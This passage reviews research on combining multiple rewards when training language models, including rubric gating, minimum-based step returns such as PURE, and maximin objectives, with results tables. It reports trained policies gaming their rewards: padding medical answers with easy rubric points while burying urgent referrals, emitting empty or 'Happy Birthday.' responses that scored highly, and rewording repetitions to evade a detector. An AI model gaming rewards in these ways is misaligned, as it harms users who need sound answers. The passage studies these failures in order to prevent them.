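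The collapse depended on the training algorithm and the model as well as on the equal-weight sum. With PPO instead of GRPO, the same equal weights gave an average accuracy of 54.3%, close to the untrained model's 55.9%. With GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, accuracy was 52.5%. A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under GRPO with equal weights.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler adjustment to GDPO. It multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's current average as a fraction of its possible range. With γ = 1, a format reward averaging 0.95 gets a factor of 0.05 and a correctness reward averaging 0.4 gets 0.6, so the weight on correctness rises 12-fold relative to format. This method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, though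 most settings had a single training run and the main comparison was with GDPO's fixed weights. Like AMRP, it shifts effort between rewards but still lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another within the same response.

### Easy points from long lists

A long list of criteria gives a response more ways to make up for failing some criteria by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, each with its own list of roughly 20 to 30 criteria. A judge model decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

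The study used two scores on HealthBench to evaluate the results. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and responses became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

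Even before training, the reward gave a policy an incentive to drop the key decision and mention one more condition or test. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

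Two other judges compared the answers without seeing any criteria. In the medical comparisons where they had a stable preference, one chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and the other 94%. The decline in appropriateness was therefore not just a result of the physicians' criteria.

### Four rules on one example

Designers have several ways to limit this kind of compensation. Suppose a medical answer has nine equally weighted criteria, three each for urgency, diagnosis and advice, and one of the urgency criteria is essential. The rules below are a plain average, credit only for complete groups, an average that drops to zero if the essential criterion fails, and a strict minimum:

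| Answer | Average | Complete groups | Essential gate | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fails only the essential criterion | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| B: meets all urgency criteria and one in each other group | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0 |
| C: meets everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the gate ranks B above A. Grouping reduces A's reward, but two complete groups can still make up for the failed one. The minimum gives A and B the same reward, so the policy gets no credit for moving from A to B.

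### Requiring criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduced a grouping method called ProRubric. A language model sorts each list into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. The reward is

R = Σ_k w_k · (1 if the response meets every criterion in group k, otherwise 0) / Σ_k w_k

where w_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Without such a clause, padding or a needless test costs nothing unless a criterion forbids it.

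The study compared ProRubric with several variants, training each three times:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
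| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One all-or-nothing verdict on everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help either, but three ordinary criteria could still offset a critical one at that weight, so a much larger weight might still help.

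The last row is the closest test of a strict minimum. The judge read one description of the whole list and returned a single verdict, rather than giving 20 to 30 separate verdicts and taking the lowest. Appropriateness matched ProRubric's, but coverage was 1.5 points lower, and in about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses, every response got the same reward. The AND doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because partial credit and a single overall score did about as well. None of these variants rewards any criterion separately.

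None of the reinforcement learning runs matched the untrained model's appropriateness. Ordinary fine-tuning on good example answers reached 66.3. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, and its responses grew to three times the length of the untrained model's. The two judges given no criteria disagreed on whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's.

The most direct test of a minimum over separate verdicts is He and colleagues' experiment on instruction following. Rewarding a response only if every verdict was positive worked better than giving partial credit, although the benchmark also counted only full success.

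### Making some criteria essential

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) generates criteria with a prompt that defines an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". But the explicit version of its reward adds up weighted verdicts, so a response that misses an essential criterion can still earn most of the credit. A *gate* prevents this by multiplying the reward by zero when an essential criterion fails.

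Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward is a weighted sum of all criteria, but it becomes zero in either of two cases:

- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5
- at least two essential criteria score from 0.5 to just under 1

Additional criteria can therefore raise a response's reward only after the response passes the gate. Across 15 benchmarks, models trained this way averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained with a reward based on checking the final answer. The new reward also added intermediate criteria and used a different scoring procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

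The gate can also be harsher than it looks, because Yu and colleagues first rescale the scores on each criterion within the group of sampled responses. If every response passes a criterion, their formula changes the lowest score to 0.5 and the highest to 1. If one response scores 0.9 on two essential criteria and the others score 1, both 0.9s become 0.5. The response then counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria and gets no reward.

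*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, uses common mistakes as vetoes. A confirmed mistake cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion.

A gate can also apply to one criterion at a time. Credit for using evidence well, for example, makes little sense if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a language model map such prerequisites for each list of criteria. Their method, GEAR, then reduces a criterion's score when its prerequisites look doubtful:

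q_i = p_i · Π_j ( q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_j )

Here p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, the product runs over its prerequisites j, and λ_j is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite j fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. If the judge scores use of evidence at 0.9 but factual accuracy, its strong prerequisite, at 0.3, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. A hard gate would reduce the 0.9 to 0, and a plain weighted sum would leave it unchanged.

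On three benchmarks covering medicine, writing and law, the rules gave these average scores:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating was worse than no gating. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid partial credit when the judge makes mistakes. In cases labelled by human annotators, hard gating kept 23% of the justified credit, while GEAR kept 65%. Lv and colleagues did not compare GEAR with a strict minimum, which would have gated every criterion on every other.

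Lv and colleagues got part of the benefit without changing the aggregation. When they wrote the prerequisites into the criteria and kept the weighted sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to GEAR's 73.3.

### Searching for the best worst dimension

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, used a nearly strict minimum to find good training examples. They worked on questions about images, where a solution can be logically tidy and still refer to something that isn't in the picture. Their method, MMS-PRM, scores a reasoning step with a formula called *augmented Chebyshev scalarization*:

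g(v) = −max_j (z_j − v_j) − ρ Σ_j (z_j − v_j)

where v_j is the step's score on dimension j, z_j is an ideal score and ρ is 0.1. The first term penalizes the largest shortfall from the ideal. The second gives some credit for every dimension, which separates candidates with the same worst score and is meant to soften the effect of a judge's mistake.

If all the ideal scores are equal, the formula reduces to

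g(v) = min_j v_j + ρ Σ_j v_j − a constant

After each round of search, MMS-PRM sets every z_j to the same number, the largest shortfall it has just found. From then on, the ideal point shifts all candidates equally and doesn't affect their ranking. The method then ranks candidates by their lowest score plus a tenth of the sum of their scores. Leaving out the constant shift, scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.28 and scores of (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) give 0.66, so the balanced candidate ranks higher. High scores can still compensate for a low one, but raising the lowest score by a small amount increases the total 11 times as much as raising another score by the same amount.

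The procedure has four stages:

1. A judge model scores each reasoning step on the dimensions relevant to it, from 1 to 10, and the method rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. A tree search extends partial solutions. At each point the policy proposes three next steps, and the search favours those with a high g, plus a bonus for branches that it has rarely visited.
3. For each complete solution, the method averages every dimension over the steps and applies g to the averages. This counts for half of the solution's score, and a correct final answer counts for the other half.
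4. The policy trains by DPO on pairs of better and worse solutions, starting with short, high-scoring ones.

A correct final answer can therefore still make up for a weak dimension when the method chooses training pairs.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, MMS-PRM averaged 73.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 71.0% for fine-tuning alone. Lv and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method and tested the results on M3CoT, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning about images:

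| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 67.4% |
| With criteria for each step | 70.1% |
| With criteria and Chebyshev search | 73.6% |
| Full method, including DPO | 79.7% |
| DPO without search | 71.2% |
| Search using a weighted sum | 75.3% |

They conclude that Chebyshev search beats a weighted sum, but it is unclear from the description whether the weighted-sum version in the last row also trained with DPO. If it did, the fair comparison is with Chebyshev search at 79.7%, which is 4.4 points better. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with Chebyshev search at 73.6%, and the weighted sum is 1.7 points better. The baseline is also uncertain, since the main results put the fine-tuned model at 75.7% on M3CoT.

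Chebyshev search found solutions with higher worst scores, but the same judge model supplied the scores for both the search and this check. Lv and colleagues did not try a strict minimum (ρ = 0), so it is also unknown whether the added sum helps.

### How judge errors add up

A strict minimum over pass-or-fail verdicts gives full reward only if the judge passes every criterion. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect response to ten criteria passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. The other 40% of perfect responses earn nothing. The table gives this share for other error rates and list lengths:

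| Met criteria wrongly failed | 3 criteria | 10 criteria | 25 criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 93% |

Grouping the criteria reduces the effect of grading errors. With 25 criteria in five groups of five and a 5% error rate on each criterion, a perfect response receives 77% of the full reward on average, compared with 28% under a single AND over all 25.

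A judge's errors tend to fall on the same responses, which makes the minimum more reliable than it would be if the errors were independent. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained for their image questions assessed 95.0% of individual criteria correctly and got every criterion right for 87.3% of responses, with about three criteria per response. Independent errors would have given 85%. Before that training, the judge got 71.7% of criteria right and every criterion right for 51.9% of responses, while independent errors would have given 35%.

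Losing reward for a perfect response is a different problem from ranking it below a worse one. Compare a perfect response to ten criteria with one that fails a single criterion, using a judge that gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time:

| Reward | Perfect response wins | Tie | Flawed response wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of criteria met | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| All or nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% |

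The AND produces more ties but fewer wrong rankings, because the flawed response earns reward only if the judge misses its one failure and makes no other mistake. This fits a suggestion by He and colleagues that partial credit may have done worse in their experiment because errors on individual criteria made the reward noisier. The AND's advantage disappears when both responses have several faults, because they nearly always tie at zero.

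With graded scores, errors lower the minimum more for balanced responses. Suppose one response should score 0.8 on all ten criteria, another should score 0.6 on one and 1.0 on the rest, and the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true minima are 0.8 and 0.6, but the average measured minima are about 0.65 and 0.60, so about three quarters of the difference is lost. This happens because an error in any of the balanced response's ten scores can lower its minimum, while the other response's minimum nearly always comes from its one weak criterion.

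### Flawed criteria and unrewarded strengths

With a strict minimum, a low score on any one criterion limits the whole reward, even if that criterion is badly written. If the judge never scores one criterion above 0.6, no response can get a reward above 0.6.

Flawed criteria are common in lists that language models write. The prompt that creates ProRubric's groups includes a warning that some of the original items may be "redundant, mutually exclusive, or simply wrong". If two criteria contradict each other, no response can meet both, so an AND over the whole list would always be zero. In the medical lists, 7.2% of criteria concerned formatting, 11.3% were duplicates and 2.6% concerned needless tests. A weighted sum counts a duplicate twice, while a minimum is unaffected if the judge scores both copies alike. But with a minimum, a low score on a formatting rule would limit the reward as much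 as an equally low score on a rule about emergencies.

People who write criteria can also create an AND by accident. Under the evaluation prompt in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge should pass an item with several requirements only if the response meets all of them. Joining two requirements with "and" in one item therefore removes partial credit, even if the final reward is an average.

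The minimum also ignores how well an answer does on every criterion except the weakest. This makes sense if a low score on that criterion makes an answer unusable, but not if the criteria are merely desirable. In the ProRubric study, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1) on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where the goal is broad coverage. In writing tasks, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so there was no need to stop high scores on other criteria from making up for a loss of appropriateness.

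### Criteria or aggregation

A study from October 2026 appears to make the choice of rule less important. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts combined into a score. They then measured how often the better-scoring response of a pair was the one people preferred:

| Rule | DeepSeek judge | Llama judge |
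| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Weighted average within a hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Weighted average, adjusted weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy, adjusted weights | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that aggregation adds little once the individual judgements have been made, and that the design of the criteria matters more. However, all four rules they tested are weighted averages, which let a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. They did not test a minimum, a gate or an all-or-nothing group. In a separate test, better criteria also had a small effect, raising agreement with human preferences from 48.1% to 49.9%.

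The test also scored existing responses and trained no policy on the different rules. Two rules can agree on nearly all ordinary responses and still reward different behaviour, because training moves the policy towards whatever its rule scores too highly. A fixed set may contain few responses padded with easy points. In the medical experiment, training on a weighted sum produced many such responses within 50 steps, and by then appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 on a smaller test set.

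The rule matters less when the qualities rise and fall together. Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. Equal weights gave an average score of 78.9, and AMRP gave 79.5. The gap was far larger in mathematics, where a policy could perfect its format while getting the answers wrong.

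## The minimum over the steps of a solution

A written solution to a mathematics problem also has parts that a model can score separately. Unlike accuracy and clarity, these parts come in a fixed order, and each depends on the ones before it. Correct algebra in the fourth line of a proof doesn't repair a false equation in the third. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) state formally that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is correct. They label the solution up to a given step, not the step alone, because it is unclear what would count as a correct step after a false one.

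The principle has exceptions. Jia and colleagues note that language models sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A model may also write a wrong line and then correct it, but a strict minimum would still penalize the solution for that line.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Researchers first used the minimum of a process reward model's step scores in best-of-n selection, to pick the solution whose lowest score is highest. The main alternative is the product of the scores. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95. One step at 0.6 and nine at 1 also have a product of 0.60, but their minimum is 0.6. The minimum therefore penalizes a solution for one very doubtful step but not for having many slightly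 doubtful ones.

Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers often train process reward models on Monte Carlo estimates. They sample several continuations from each point in a solution and record how many reach the correct answer. Many process reward models therefore estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer, rather than whether each step is correct. Suppose the scores for a solution are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The 0.2 may only mean that the problem looked hard at the start, and taking the minimum would penalize a solution that overcame that difficulty. The last score already takes the whole solution into account. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last score worked significantly better than the minimum or the product for models trained on Monte Carlo estimates, and that the opposite held for models trained on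 labels from humans or a judge model.

In other comparisons, the minimum has no clear lead. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the minimum worked well in best-of-n, but that the product worked better in weighted voting. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In *SCAN* (2025), voting weighted by each solution's minimum did better than picking the solution with the highest minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but uses the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

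### Giving credit to individual steps

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train on the minimum in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They used PPO to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, rewarding it at the end of each solution with the lowest step score. Accuracy fell on both of their mathematics benchmarks. On the easier one, GSM8K, the best reward was the *highest* step score, which has no logical justification. The process reward model had only 300 million parameters, so its scores may have been too poor for a fair test of any rule for combining them.

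A process reward model also allows training to treat the steps of one solution differently. The usual method gives each step a *return*, the sum of its own reward and all later ones, and makes steps with high returns more likely. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that this sum causes overoptimization, and that training should maximize the quantity used in best-of-n:

E[ min(r₁, …, rₙ) ]

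where rᵢ is the score of step i. Their method, PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning), finds the worst step w and gives step t the return

- min(r_t, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w
- 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it, while later steps can't have caused it. For a solution with scores 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and no discounting, the returns are:

| Step | Score | Summed return | Minimum-form return |
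| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the return is the sum of the step scores, a wrong step can still get a positive return when a good step follows it. A policy can also raise the sum by adding steps with positive scores, whereas adding steps can never raise the minimum.

PURE implements this by changing the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone. Each score becomes

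rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and the code adds up the new scores as usual. The weights are those of the soft minimum, without its KL term. At T = 0.1, the setting used in training, the wrong step in the example gets over 99.999% of the weight, and the returns match the table. At T = 1 it gets only 57%, and the returns are −0.01, −0.12, −0.23 and 0.11.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training. Its first three steps planned an approach and the other six carried it out, with errors. The summed returns were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for the rest, so training on them would teach the policy to plan without solving the problem. The minimum-form returns were negative at every step and, at the illustration's setting of T = 1, lowest at the first wrong step. At T = 0.1, the first five steps would all get about −0.66,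 although the first four were correct.

### A flaw in the minimum-form return

A worse step can get a higher return when all the earlier scores are positive. Suppose a solution's first two steps score 0.9 and 0.6. A third step that scores 0.7 gets a return of 0, because the second step is still the worst. A third step that scores 0.5 becomes the worst and gets a return of 0.5. At T = 0.1, the two returns are 0.18 and 0.36, so the worse step still gets the higher one. A worse third step does lower the returns of the earlier steps, but training reinforces the third step itself more strongly.

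The error arises because a step's return leaves out the rewards from before that step. This is harmless if a step can't affect earlier rewards, but in PURE a low score reduces the weight of the steps before it. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles such objectives by adding information about past rewards to the state. For a minimum, that information is the lowest score so far, and the reward for each later step can be the change it makes to that score. The third step then gets 0 if it scores 0.7 and −0.1 if it scores 0.5, which is the right order. A language model's state is the text so far, and the reward model can recover all the earlier scores from that text, so this version would need no extra input.

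*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) offers another alternative, replacing the sum in the standard equations for returns. A step's return can then be the lower of its own reward and the next step's return, which gives 0.7 or 0.5 for the third step. Cheng and colleagues did not compare PURE with either alternative, so how much the flaw matters in practice is unknown. It should matter least when most solutions contain a step with a negative score.

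### Results with three models

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions with human labels for each step. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems, with three kinds of reward: process rewards alone, a *verifiable reward* of 1 for a correct final answer, and a mixture in which only a tenth of the problems had known answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run:

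| Model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifiable rewards | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summed returns, training collapsed at step 25, with or without verifiable rewards. By step 80 the average had fallen to about 30, well below the untrained model's. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. This is strong evidence against summing raw step scores, but weaker evidence for the minimum itself. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the stability to the limited range of the returns, which no longer grow with the number of steps in a solution. An average of the step scores would also have a limited range, but they did not test one.

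The best result, 53.3, also depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23. The model trained with the mixture solved 33 of its 40 problems, and the model trained with verifiable rewards solved 24. Without AMC23, the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 46.0 for the mixture and about 45.3 for each of the other two rewards. On the other two models, even without AMC23, the mixture leads verifiable rewards by about 3.4 points.

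Cheng and colleagues chose T = 0.1 after comparing three settings on Qwen2.5-7B, which gave average scores of 42.8 at 0.01, 45.6 at 0.1 and 42.8 at 1. They describe these as runs on the mixture. But the five benchmark scores for 0.1 are identical to those in the main results for process rewards alone, so one of the two sets may be mislabeled.

### Answers with nothing to find fault with

Overoptimization still appeared when the policy trained on process rewards alone. Around step 270, the learned reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had started to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the reward model scored these responses highly. The reward model processes a response from left to right and scores each step without the text that comes after it, so the scores don't reflect that no solution follows.

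Taking the minimum can't prevent this, because it covers only the steps that are present. If an empty response scores 0.65 and an honest attempt scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the empty response has the higher minimum. "Every step is correct" is trivially true of a response without steps. A good solution must also reach an answer, which the minimum of step scores doesn't require.

The minimum may encourage short responses, since each additional step is another chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues saw policies put a whole solution into a single step by leaving out the blank lines that separate steps. They blamed this on a baseline that penalized responses with more steps, and replaced it with one that averages over tokens.

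In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented the empty answers. But those rewards also credited long, repetitive responses whose final answers were correct. When they doubled the weight of the process rewards in the mixture, training collapsed at step 365, four steps after such responses first appeared. Treating these responses as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

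### A replication with other reward models

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used PURE's code to train the same three Qwen2.5 models, with three runs for each combination of model and reward. They compared two process reward models built from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The other saw the same solutions without labels and learned from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being correct. With process rewards alone, the outcomes were:

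| Policy | Trained with human labels | Trained without labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers from about step 30 | One-step answers from about step 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 steps | No collapse in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred steps | No collapse in 532 steps |

Taking the minimum therefore did not guarantee the 200 stable steps that Cheng and colleagues saw. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't reliably help. All three policies still collapsed with the human-labelled reward model, and the smallest collapsed earlier in one comparison. Gadetsky and colleagues used a different base for their reward model and, for process rewards alone, twice the learning rate, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The learning rate can't explain the failures with mixed rewards, because both teams used the same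 rate there.

The one-step answers also suggest that the baseline was not the only reason the policy wrote them. The policy wrote a correct opening, such as the two cases of an absolute-value equation, and stopped. These openings scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

When training did not collapse, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks with the unsupervised reward model alone, compared with 52.6% with verifiable rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues then used labels from the unsupervised model to train another reward model with ordinary supervision. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote full solutions as one long step, so the labels seem to determine which shortcut a policy finds. All of these runs used the minimum form, so there is no comparison with a sum.

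### Alternatives to the minimum

Other methods keep the sum but change what it adds up. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict h(t), the chance that step t goes wrong given that everything before it was right. The reward for the step is

r_t = log(1 − h(t))

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance that the whole solution is right. Because none of them is positive, extra steps can't raise the total, and every doubt about a step lowers it, not just the largest one. Zhang and colleagues report that training on this reward resisted overoptimization and matched verifiable rewards without using known answers. An empty response could still be a problem in principle, because a sum with no terms is 0, the highest possible total. The method relies on the model to recognize that such a response won't lead to the right answer.

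*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) rewards each step for how much it improves the partial solution's prospects. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this improved the model more steadily than rewards built from ordinary step scores, which led to longer responses with high process scores but lower accuracy. The comparison does not include PURE.

The weakest-link principle can also help train the process reward model itself, using only final answers as labels. Jia and colleagues first let the most suspicious point in a solution determine the prediction for the whole solution. The model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave trivial scores at earlier points, because the last point alone is enough to predict the label. They then replaced this strict rule with an average that gives more weight to suspicious points, using the same kind of weights as PURE. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model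 scored 40.2 at finding the first error in a solution, averaged over four problem sets, compared with 38.1 for the next best method trained without human step labels.

### Fewer steps or less compute

Cheng and colleagues also report that runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. They call this a threefold gain in efficiency, but the compute per step can depend on the reward.

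Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured that cost in 1,668 training runs on six small models. Their main *dense reward*, one that gives different parts of a response different credit, cut each response into six segments and sampled four continuations at each cut to estimate the chance of success. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy compared with GRPO on final answers alone was:

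| Held equal | Difference in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so the same budget allowed 50 updates with the dense reward and 584 with ordinary GRPO. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the dense reward still scored 6.8 points below ordinary GRPO when both used the same number of tokens. In a separate test with longer responses, none of four dense-reward variants beat ordinary GRPO given the same training time.

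Singh and colleagues tested neither a minimum form nor a process reward model trained on human labels. PURE's reward model only reads each response, without generating continuations, so the 14.3-point deficit doesn't apply to it. The closest comparison is with a small learned critic that predicted success from the policy's internal features. With the same number of tokens, its two versions finished 0.4 points below and 0.7 points above ordinary GRPO. They added 23 to 24% to training time, and with equal training time they were 1.2 and 0.7 points behind.

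If PURE needs only 30% of the steps, it would save time as long as each step took less than 3.3 times as long. A single pass through a 7-billion-parameter reward model is unlikely to make a step that much longer. But Cheng and colleagues counted steps rather than hours, and did not include the time spent training the reward model and labelling its data. The comparison also depends on how well they tuned the run with verifiable rewards. When Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, its accuracy at the same token budget rose by 1.9 points, more than the dense reward's lead at equal updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

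## Maximin objectives and constrained reinforcement learning

Process reward models, like ensembles and lists of criteria, let a designer give each output its own minimum. The designer can also average each component over all of the policy's outputs first, and then train the policy to raise the lowest average. With J_i(π) for the average score on component i under policy π, the two objectives are

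- average of minima: E[ min_i r_i(x, y) ]
- minimum of averages: min_i J_i(π)

The average of the outputs' lowest scores is never larger than the lowest average score on any one component. An output's lowest score is at most its score on component j, so the average of the lowest scores is at most J_j, the average score on component j. This is true for every j, including the one with the lowest average.

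### Two objectives with different best policies

Suppose a policy can produce three outputs with two scores each: A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.4, 0.4).

| Policy | Average scores | Average of minima | Minimum of averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A half the time, B half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

C scores higher on the average of minima, but the even mix scores higher on the minimum of averages, even though every output in that mix fails completely on one component.

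If the components are conditions that every answer should meet, such as accuracy and safety, the average of minima is the better fit, because a safe answer to one user doesn't make up for a dangerous answer to another. But this objective still averages over outputs, so it can favor a policy that sometimes fails. A policy whose minimum reward is 0.9 on 99% of outputs and 0 on the rest averages 0.891, which scores higher than a policy that always gets 0.85. Ruling out rare failures requires a stricter condition than either objective.

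The minimum of averages suits goals such as fairness between groups of users or balance between tasks. If two groups prefer different styles, the even mix gives each group an average of 0.5, while C gives each 0.4. Across tasks, the per-output minimum is often undefined, because an answer to a logic puzzle has no chemistry score.

### Raising a common floor

The minimum of averages is awkward to optimize directly, but it has an equivalent form with an extra variable t:

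maximize t, subject to J_i(π) ≥ t for every i

Here t is a floor under all the averages. To handle the constraints, give each one a weight w_i ≥ 0 and add them to the objective:

t + Σ_i w_i (J_i(π) − t) = t(1 − Σ_i w_i) + Σ_i w_i J_i(π)

An adversary picks the weights to make this as small as possible. If the weights didn't add up to one, the policy's side could make the first term as large as it liked by choosing t. The adversary therefore has to make them add up to one, which removes t and leaves

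max over π of min over w of Σ_i w_i J_i(π)

The policy trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that change as it learns. The same weights apply to all outputs, whereas a per-output minimum lets the adversary choose new weights for each one. The average of the minima is therefore never higher than the minimum of the averages.

For fixed J_i, the adversary would put all the weight on the lowest average. A common way to move more gradually is the exponential-weights update:

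w_i ← w_i exp(−η J_i) / Σ_j w_j exp(−η J_j)

where η sets the speed. From equal weights, with averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and η = 1, one update gives weights of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43. If the averages stay the same for ten updates, the weights become 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. The first update gives the same weights as the soft minimum with β = 1/η, but later ones add up the evidence from every round, so even a small gap eventually attracts nearly all the weight.

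Knowing the right weights isn't always enough to find the right policy. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example like the one above. Its three actions score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the adversary's best weights are equal. Under those weights the first two actions tie at 1.5, so always choosing the first maximizes the weighted sum, but that policy averages 0 on the second reward. Only a policy that chooses each of the first two actions half the time averages 1.5 on both rewards.

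A training run can alternate for the same reason. In the example with outputs A, B and C, suppose the weights start equal and the policy always produces A. With η = 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the policy switches to B, which makes the weights equal again. The lower of each policy's two average scores is 0, although the scores averaged over the whole run are 0.5 on both components.

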